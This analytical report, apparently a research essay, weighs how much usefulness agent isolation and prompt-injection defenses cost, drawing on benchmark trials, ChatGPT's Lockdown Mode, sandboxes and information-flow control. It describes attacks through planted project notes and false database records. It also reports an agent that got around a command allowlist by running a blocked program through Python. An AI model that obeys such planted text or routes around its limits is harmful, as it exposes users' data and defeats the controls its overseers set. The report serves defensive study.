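Read-only mode follows the same pattern. Its 34-point loss combines a task to build parts of a takeaway-ordering system with an audit of bike dispatch data. The share of checks passed fell from 82% to 25% on the ordering task, because the agent couldn't save changes, but only from 54% to 50% on the audit. People who use read-only mode for analysis, its intended use, would lose much less than the average suggests.

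Project trust cut attack success from 75.8% to 50.4% but lowered usefulness by 20 points. The entire loss came from Gemini CLI, which would not start in a folder marked as untrusted. The other four agents in the comparison passed every usefulness check.

### Cheap limits and ways around them

Restricting agents to a list of allowed commands lowered their performance on legitimate work by only 1.5 points, because the listed commands were enough for nearly all of it. The restriction cut attack success by 48.1 points, but half of the attack checks still succeeded.

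In one run of Qwen Code, an attack succeeded through the project's notes, which falsely described an unauthorized program as a required test. Qwen Code's list of allowed commands blocked the program, so the agent ran it through Python, which was on the list. The attacker achieved all three goals, and the agent also completed everything the user had asked for. In another run, the agent finished the same task without the program.

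Many Claude Code users have approved every Python command in advance, so the agent can run any code through Python without asking. A list of allowed commands is enforced outside the model, but it isolates the agent only weakly if one of those commands can run anything. An operating-system sandbox would still limit whatever Python ran.

The effectiveness of file path limits varied even more. Turning them on reduced the attack success rate from 100% to zero in Codex CLI and from 90% to zero in gptme, but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code and 90% in Qwen Code. Codex's setting uses its operating-system sandbox. The rules tested in Claude Code may have covered its file tools but not its shell commands, though Zhu and colleagues don't explain the difference. Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot have path limits that users can't turn off, and attacks still succeeded at least 90% of the time. The survey accurately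 counts these limits as active by default, but that is little evidence that they work.

Restricting access to MCP tools worked well only when the attack relied on a tool that the user's work didn't require. This was true in two of the three tasks, where removing access cut attack success from 83% to 8%. In the third, the attacker had planted false records about staff roles and policy exceptions in a database the agent had to consult. The agent could do the damage with tools it was allowed to keep, so attack success fell only from 82% to 77%.

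In this third task, the user and the attacker needed the same capability, but the defenses did not always disrupt the user's work. The permissions barely affected the work because they left that capability in place, and they gave little protection for the same reason. Network isolation removed it, which stopped both the attack and the work. To do better than either, a rule has to distinguish the user's use of a tool from the attacker's.

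Blocking an attack can also improve the result for the user. Without a list of forbidden commands, the agents sometimes copied a secret signing key into the report they were writing, which spoiled the report. The list prevented this, and it accounts for about half of the additional usefulness checks that the agents passed. But every task in the benchmark contained an attack, so these gains would mostly disappear when there is no attack. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how much the mechanisms hurt performance in that case.

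The filter for planted instructions had the least effect. A comparison was possible only for gptme, where attacks succeeded in 14 of 60 checks with the filter and 16 of 60 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The filter looks for wording typical of injections, but these attacks were written as routine work steps.

### What approval added

In these trials, automatic approval skipped all permission checks, unlike Claude Code's auto mode. Attack success rose from 29.2% to 95.6%, and usefulness from 77.1% to 95.4%.

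In the runs that required approval, a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered the requests. The 29.2% is therefore better evidence about reviews by a model, such as those in Claude Code and Codex, than about human approval, which these runs did not test.

The same reviewer's effects varied widely between agents. With Gemini CLI, it held attack success to 3.3% and lowered usefulness by only 2.3 points compared with skipping approval. With Qwen Code, it stopped every attack but lowered usefulness by 44.6 points. With Codex CLI, it let through 81.7% of the attack checks. The agents probably differ in which actions they submit for approval and how much information they include, so even a good reviewer may not be enough if the requests are poor.

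### Designs missing from the trials

Zhu and colleagues tested only what the six agents already offered, so none of the nine mechanisms quarantines untrusted text or carries labels through the agent's work. Most measurements of how those two designs affect performance come from their own developers' tests, in which FIDES reduced task completion far more than SPIDES did later with stronger models. Those tests used office and web tasks, so they can't show whether labels would reduce a coding agent's performance less than network isolation would.

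Labels would also be a poor replacement for a sandbox in the package task, because once information-flow control had allowed the installation, it would not detect the package's script contacting the attacker's server. It would be more useful against the false database records. If software had labeled those records untrusted, a rule could have let the agent read them but stopped it from deleting evidence or changing anyone's privileges based on their contents.

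## What do opt-in modes and default settings reveal about the usefulness vendors expected to lose?

OpenAI's choice of defaults suggests that it expected most ChatGPT users to lose more from isolation than they gained. Defaults don't show how much usefulness a vendor expected to lose, because a vendor that considers attacks rare will leave even a slightly inconvenient protection off. Vendors may also have left isolation off for other reasons, such as the work of labeling data. Some coding agents even run in a sandbox by default partly because the sandbox makes them more useful.

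### What Lockdown Mode turns off

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that closes most routes by which stolen data could leave. OpenAI announced it on February 13, 2026, in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. At first only organizations on the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans could use it, and their administrators decided which members it applied to. On June 4 OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, and to small businesses that manage their own subscriptions.

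ChatGPT can still read and follow planted instructions in this mode, but it has few ways to send anything to an attacker. Suppose a planted instruction tells it to open a web address containing the user's bank balance. ChatGPT can read only copies of pages that OpenAI has already saved, so the attacker's server never receives the request.

The current restrictions come from OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page:

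| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Saved pages only |
| Images in ordinary answers | May not appear |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | No network access |
| File downloads by ChatGPT | Off |
| Apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode |
| Apps in managed workspaces | Whatever the administrator allows |
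| File uploads, memory, shared conversations and image generation | Unchanged |
| Codex's network access | Unchanged |

OpenAI says it disabled some features entirely because it couldn't give strong deterministic guarantees that data would be safe in them. It kept browsing in a reduced form. It also offers saved-page search separately. According to OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, pages in that search may be missing or out of date, and those that need a login or rely heavily on scripts may be incomplete. These limits would matter more to someone checking today's train times than to someone researching the history of a law.

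Apps are the main remaining gap. OpenAI advises administrators not to let ChatGPT make changes through an app, even a trusted one, unless they can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. For example, a comment on a shared document could carry data to anyone who can read the document. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers at the security company Check Point had also found a bug that let them get around Lockdown Mode. OpenAI then fixed the bug.

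OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels on the same day as the mode. They mark features whose risks the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address, mostly ones that use the network. A developer who turns on network access in Codex, for example, sees the label beside the setting with an explanation of the danger, but the label doesn't restrict the agent. OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once better safeguards make the risk acceptable for general use.

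### Who OpenAI thinks needs it

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode for "a small set of highly security-conscious users", such as executives, and said it "is not necessary for most users". When the mode reached personal accounts, Dane Stuckey, the company's security chief, repeated that it was "not meant for everyone". He acknowledged that it made ChatGPT less useful but considered the tradeoff worthwhile for people at elevated risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle.

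Willison infers from Lockdown Mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly stop a determined data thief. That is a fair inference, because the mode would add little if the defaults already closed the same routes. The mode's existence doesn't show how often such thefts succeed, though, and ChatGPT's defaults include some protections against leaks through web addresses.

Willison also argues that, of the three parts of the lethal trifecta, the outward channel is by far the easiest to restrict without making a system much less useful. OpenAI restricted that channel but still decided that the restriction wasn't worthwhile for most people. Either it still makes the product much less useful, or OpenAI thought most users had little to gain from it.

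### The argument from defaults

A vendor that builds a protection but leaves it off by default presumably expects most users to lose more than they gain from it. Once the protection is built, turning it on for everyone would take little extra work, and a security team would normally want to do so, so somebody must have had a reason to leave it off.

The comparison can be written as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the chance that an attack hits a user in a given year, *H* the harm it would do, *r* the share of that harm the protection prevents, and *L* the value of the usefulness the user loses in that year. The protection is worth turning on if

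*p* × *r* × *H* > *L*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing $5,000, and a protection would prevent 90% of such losses. The protection would be worth only 45 cents a year, and losing live search for one afternoon would outweigh that. So if a vendor leaves a protection off by default, it thought the lost usefulness, *L*, was larger than the protection's expected benefit, which may have been tiny.

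OpenAI seems to have thought the risk of prompt injection was fairly small. In June, its help page said that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk" but could become more serious, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*. By December, OpenAI had dropped that sentence and called prompt injection "a known security risk", but Lockdown Mode remained optional.

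Other details suggest that OpenAI also expected a noticeable loss. People who have chosen Lockdown Mode on a personal account can turn it off for a single chat, and OpenAI would have had little reason to add that option if they rarely missed what the mode removes. OpenAI also says that some regulated workspaces may have saved-page search on by default. Those customers lose the same live results as anyone else, but a leak could harm them far more. We would expect this default if OpenAI weighs harm against usefulness differently for different customers.

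Google's choices in Chrome support the argument less clearly. Parker wrote that Google would tune the limits on which sites its agent may use to "reduce unnecessary friction", so Google expected them to get in people's way. But Google said it started with a simpler gate because it was unsure of the right balance. A company that doesn't know how much usefulness strict limits would remove may start with loose ones just as readily as a company that expects to lose a lot. "Unnecessary" friction also suggests mistakes, such as blocking a grocer's site that the task requires, and a better gate would make fewer of them.

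Microsoft's advice on FIDES is even weaker evidence of an expected loss in usefulness. Microsoft tells developers that they can do without it in three situations:

- All the agent's inputs come from one trusted source and all its outputs go to one trusted place.
- The agent has no privileged tools, so the worst outcome is a wrong answer.
- The developer is building a prototype, and labeling would slow the work down.

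In the first two situations FIDES has little to protect, and in the third using it takes up the developer's time. Microsoft doesn't cite fewer finished tasks as a reason to leave FIDES off, but it knows about the problem, since it lists overly cautious labels among the current limits and asks developers for suggestions.

### Other reasons to leave isolation off

The engineering work that isolation requires could explain much of the pattern, even if vendors expected no loss of usefulness. Information-flow control needs labels and policies, and Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance". Sandboxes must also withstand deliberate attacks. Zed, which makes a code editor with a sandbox, describes an attack that replaces an approved folder with a link to the user's home folder just after the user approves a command and before the command starts. Zed's sandbox catches this attack only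 because its developers anticipated it.

That explanation fits FIDES and the small coding agents that have no sandbox. It can't explain why Lockdown Mode is off by default, because OpenAI has finished building it and offers it to free users. Shipping common tools with accurate labels would be a good test. If developers still left the checks off, lost usefulness would become the more likely reason.

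The two explanations also overlap, because design work can recover some usefulness. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) analyzes, without running a language model, how the arrangement of agents in a system affects how much usefulness is lost when labels are enforced. Some features of the arrangement had a rank correlation of up to 0.96 with the loss. Giving sensitive tools to separate agents could reduce the loss, since a label picked up by one agent then spreads less, but the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. A vendor that reports a large loss from information-flow control may therefore just have arranged its agents badly.

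Another plausible reason is that assistants depend on other companies' tools. Customers want assistants that work with hundreds of services, and the vendor can't check what each service does with the data it receives. A strict rule would break connections customers already rely on. OpenAI gives roughly this reason for letting workspace administrators choose which apps stay available in Lockdown Mode, saying that some critical work depends on them.

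Google owns Gmail and Docs, and Microsoft owns Outlook and SharePoint, yet neither company appears to use a quarantined model or full information-flow control by default in its office assistant. This suggests that outside tools aren't the main obstacle to isolation, though they may explain why vendors don't isolate connectors.

Open-ended browsing is a harder case, because the agent can't know in advance which sites it will need. A short list of approved sites would stop the agent from doing its job, while a long one would give an attacker many sites to use. This poor fit helps explain why the loss of usefulness would be large, more than it competes with the argument from defaults. But if it were the whole explanation, vendors would isolate browser agents by default for jobs confined to one site, and Claude in Chrome's list of approved domains is opt-in even for a company that uses the agent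 only on a supplier's portal.

Competition gives vendors a reason to launch before isolation is ready. Perplexity, Anthropic and OpenAI all released browser agents between July and October 2025. Buyers can easily see when an agent refuses a task, but not when it prevents a theft. A cautious vendor would therefore lose customers even if its product was better overall.

Cursor and OpenAI both loosened their restrictions over time. Cursor's sandbox originally gave commands no network access and now lets them reach dozens of sites. OpenAI added sign-in to its cloud browser less than seven weeks after launch. If vendors mainly wanted to launch quickly, we might expect stricter defaults once their products were established. Both changes instead suggest that users missed what the restrictions removed, though the companies may also have been matching their rivals. Records of why people abandoned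 tasks or switched products could distinguish between these two explanations.

Some vendors may also delay isolation because they expect better models to make it unnecessary, though many kept adding it in 2026. Attack success rates have fallen quickly in vendors' tests, and a company may not want to spend a year building a quarantine that its next model won't need. OpenAI's plan to remove Elevated Risk labels as safeguards improve is consistent with this. But vendors with that much confidence in their models would stop adding isolation. Zed turned its sandbox on for everyone because it doesn't think anyone has solved the problem of agents that can't be trusted to judge what users want, and OpenAI itself extended Lockdown Mode to more people.

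The least flattering explanation is that customers bear the losses. If a user loses $5,000 to theft and the vendor gets only some bad publicity, the vendor will care more about keeping a feature people would miss than about preventing the theft. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* supports this explanation, because the company offers labeled features on an early-access basis, outside the standard warranties for its generally available services. A customer who turns on such a feature after reading the warning has presumably accepted more of the risk. The terms don't settle who would pay in every case, but they show that OpenAI wants customers to bear more of the risk.

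A vendor's rules for its own staff are one test, because the vendor itself bears any loss of usefulness. OpenAI (2026) described in May how it runs Codex internally. Staff must keep the sandbox on, and their web searches use only saved pages. The network rules allow expected sites, block some others and require approval for unfamiliar ones. The sandbox rule is stricter than the one for ordinary customers, who can turn the sandbox off completely. The network rules are looser, because the product as shipped gives commands no network access at all. OpenAI also sells companies the same controls it uses on its own employees.

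Opt-in modes and default settings are mixed evidence of how much usefulness vendors expected to lose. A change in who pays for data theft would be more informative. If courts or insurers made vendors cover those losses, and vendors then turned on protections they already had, the earlier defaults would have reflected who bore the losses. If vendors still left the protections off, expected loss of usefulness would be a more convincing explanation.

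### When isolation made agents more useful

Isolation often makes coding agents more useful, because a developer can let an agent work alone if it can't do much damage. This runs against the premise of the argument from defaults, that isolation takes something away from users. Cursor chose sandboxing over a more detailed list of approved commands so that its agent could run commands automatically and interrupt the developer less. Cursor has reported that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and Anthropic's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. Anthropic also supplies a ready-made container for Claude Code so that developers can leave the agent running unattended.

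Zed's sandbox, on by default since version 1.14, lets the agent request an exception if it gives a reason. Zed presents this as a compromise between having users approve every action, which is tedious, and letting the agent do anything on the computer.

OpenAI's products give the clearest comparison, because the company chose opposite defaults for internet access in Codex and ChatGPT. When Codex launched as a cloud agent in May 2025, its containers had no internet access, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025). OpenAI added access less than three weeks later. Willison (2025), in *Codex agent internet access*, quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that it was "off by default" and involved "complex tradeoffs". It was still off by default in December 2026, while ChatGPT searches the live web unless someone restricts it.

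A possible explanation for this difference is that chat users would lose more usefulness than coding users. A coding agent can do much of its work on files already in the project, but a chat assistant without live search can't answer many of the questions people ask it. OpenAI's general confidence in its models can't explain the difference, since it would apply to both products. However, a coding agent also poses a different danger because it can run any command, which gives OpenAI an independent reason to be stricter with Codex.

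Coding agents have several advantages over browser agents, the first being that their network needs are fairly predictable. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* includes a preset list of about 70 domains that developers commonly need, such as package registries. No comparable list would cover every site a browser agent might need to plan a holiday. Users can also limit the coding agent to requests that normally only fetch data. This would block ordinary file uploads, though data could still leave in a web address.

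Version control also makes mistakes in code easier to undo, while a sent email can't be taken back and a payment is hard to reverse.

Coding agents also had more approval prompts to remove, since browser agents ask mainly before purchases, messages and similar actions. Sandboxing the browser wouldn't make those prompts less necessary, because these actions take place in the user's account on someone else's website.

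An isolated coding agent can therefore do most of its work inside the barrier, while a browser agent has to do most of its work outside it. This also explains why Zhu and colleagues found in their trials that even coding agents lose a lot of their usefulness when a task needs the network.

### Expected and measured cost

Vendors' expectations may have come from tests that are now out of date or that exaggerate the loss of usefulness. Tallam and Miller cite a result in which CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. In *AgentSys* (2026), which proposes a competing defense, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only about 30% of harmless tasks. It also used 6.09 million tokens, compared with 2.60 million for the defense Progent and 2.37 million for another, DRIFT. A vendor that saw the lower completion rate would have good reason to reject CaMeL, but the rate varies greatly with the test.

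SPIDES, with newer models, did much better at keeping agents useful, but Zverev and colleagues released it only in October 2026, after vendors had chosen most of the defaults described here. Its main measured drawback was that it roughly doubled the estimated token cost of a task. Much of the increase comes from the quarantined model, since SOPGuard, which doesn't have one, used far fewer extra tokens. A vendor that charges a flat monthly fee would have to absorb the increase, which is another reason to leave such a design off, even if users would barely notice it.

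Poor comparisons can also make a defense seem to reduce an agent's usefulness more than it does. *The Price of Safety* (2026) reports tests of four defenses that protect an agent's stored memories from planted text. None measurably reduced the accuracy of the agent's answers when there was no attack, although the tests could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Most of the loss reported in an earlier test came from a change of model, not from the defense. The figures don't apply to the isolation designs discussed here, which are different defenses, but tests of those designs also need to use the same model with and without the defense.

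No vendor appears to have published a comparison of its own product with and without a quarantined model or information-flow control. Microsoft's researchers have tested FIDES and SPIDES on benchmarks, which can't show how often people would abandon a real task. Anthropic and Cursor counted interruptions, so their figures don't show whether the agent finished more work.

A vendor could measure how much usefulness is lost by turning on an isolation architecture for a random group of consenting users, with the same model as everyone else. It would need to track finished tasks, approval requests, running costs and how many people turned the protection off. If the group finished nearly as much work as other users and kept the protection on, the vendor would need a reason other than lost usefulness to leave it off for everyone else.
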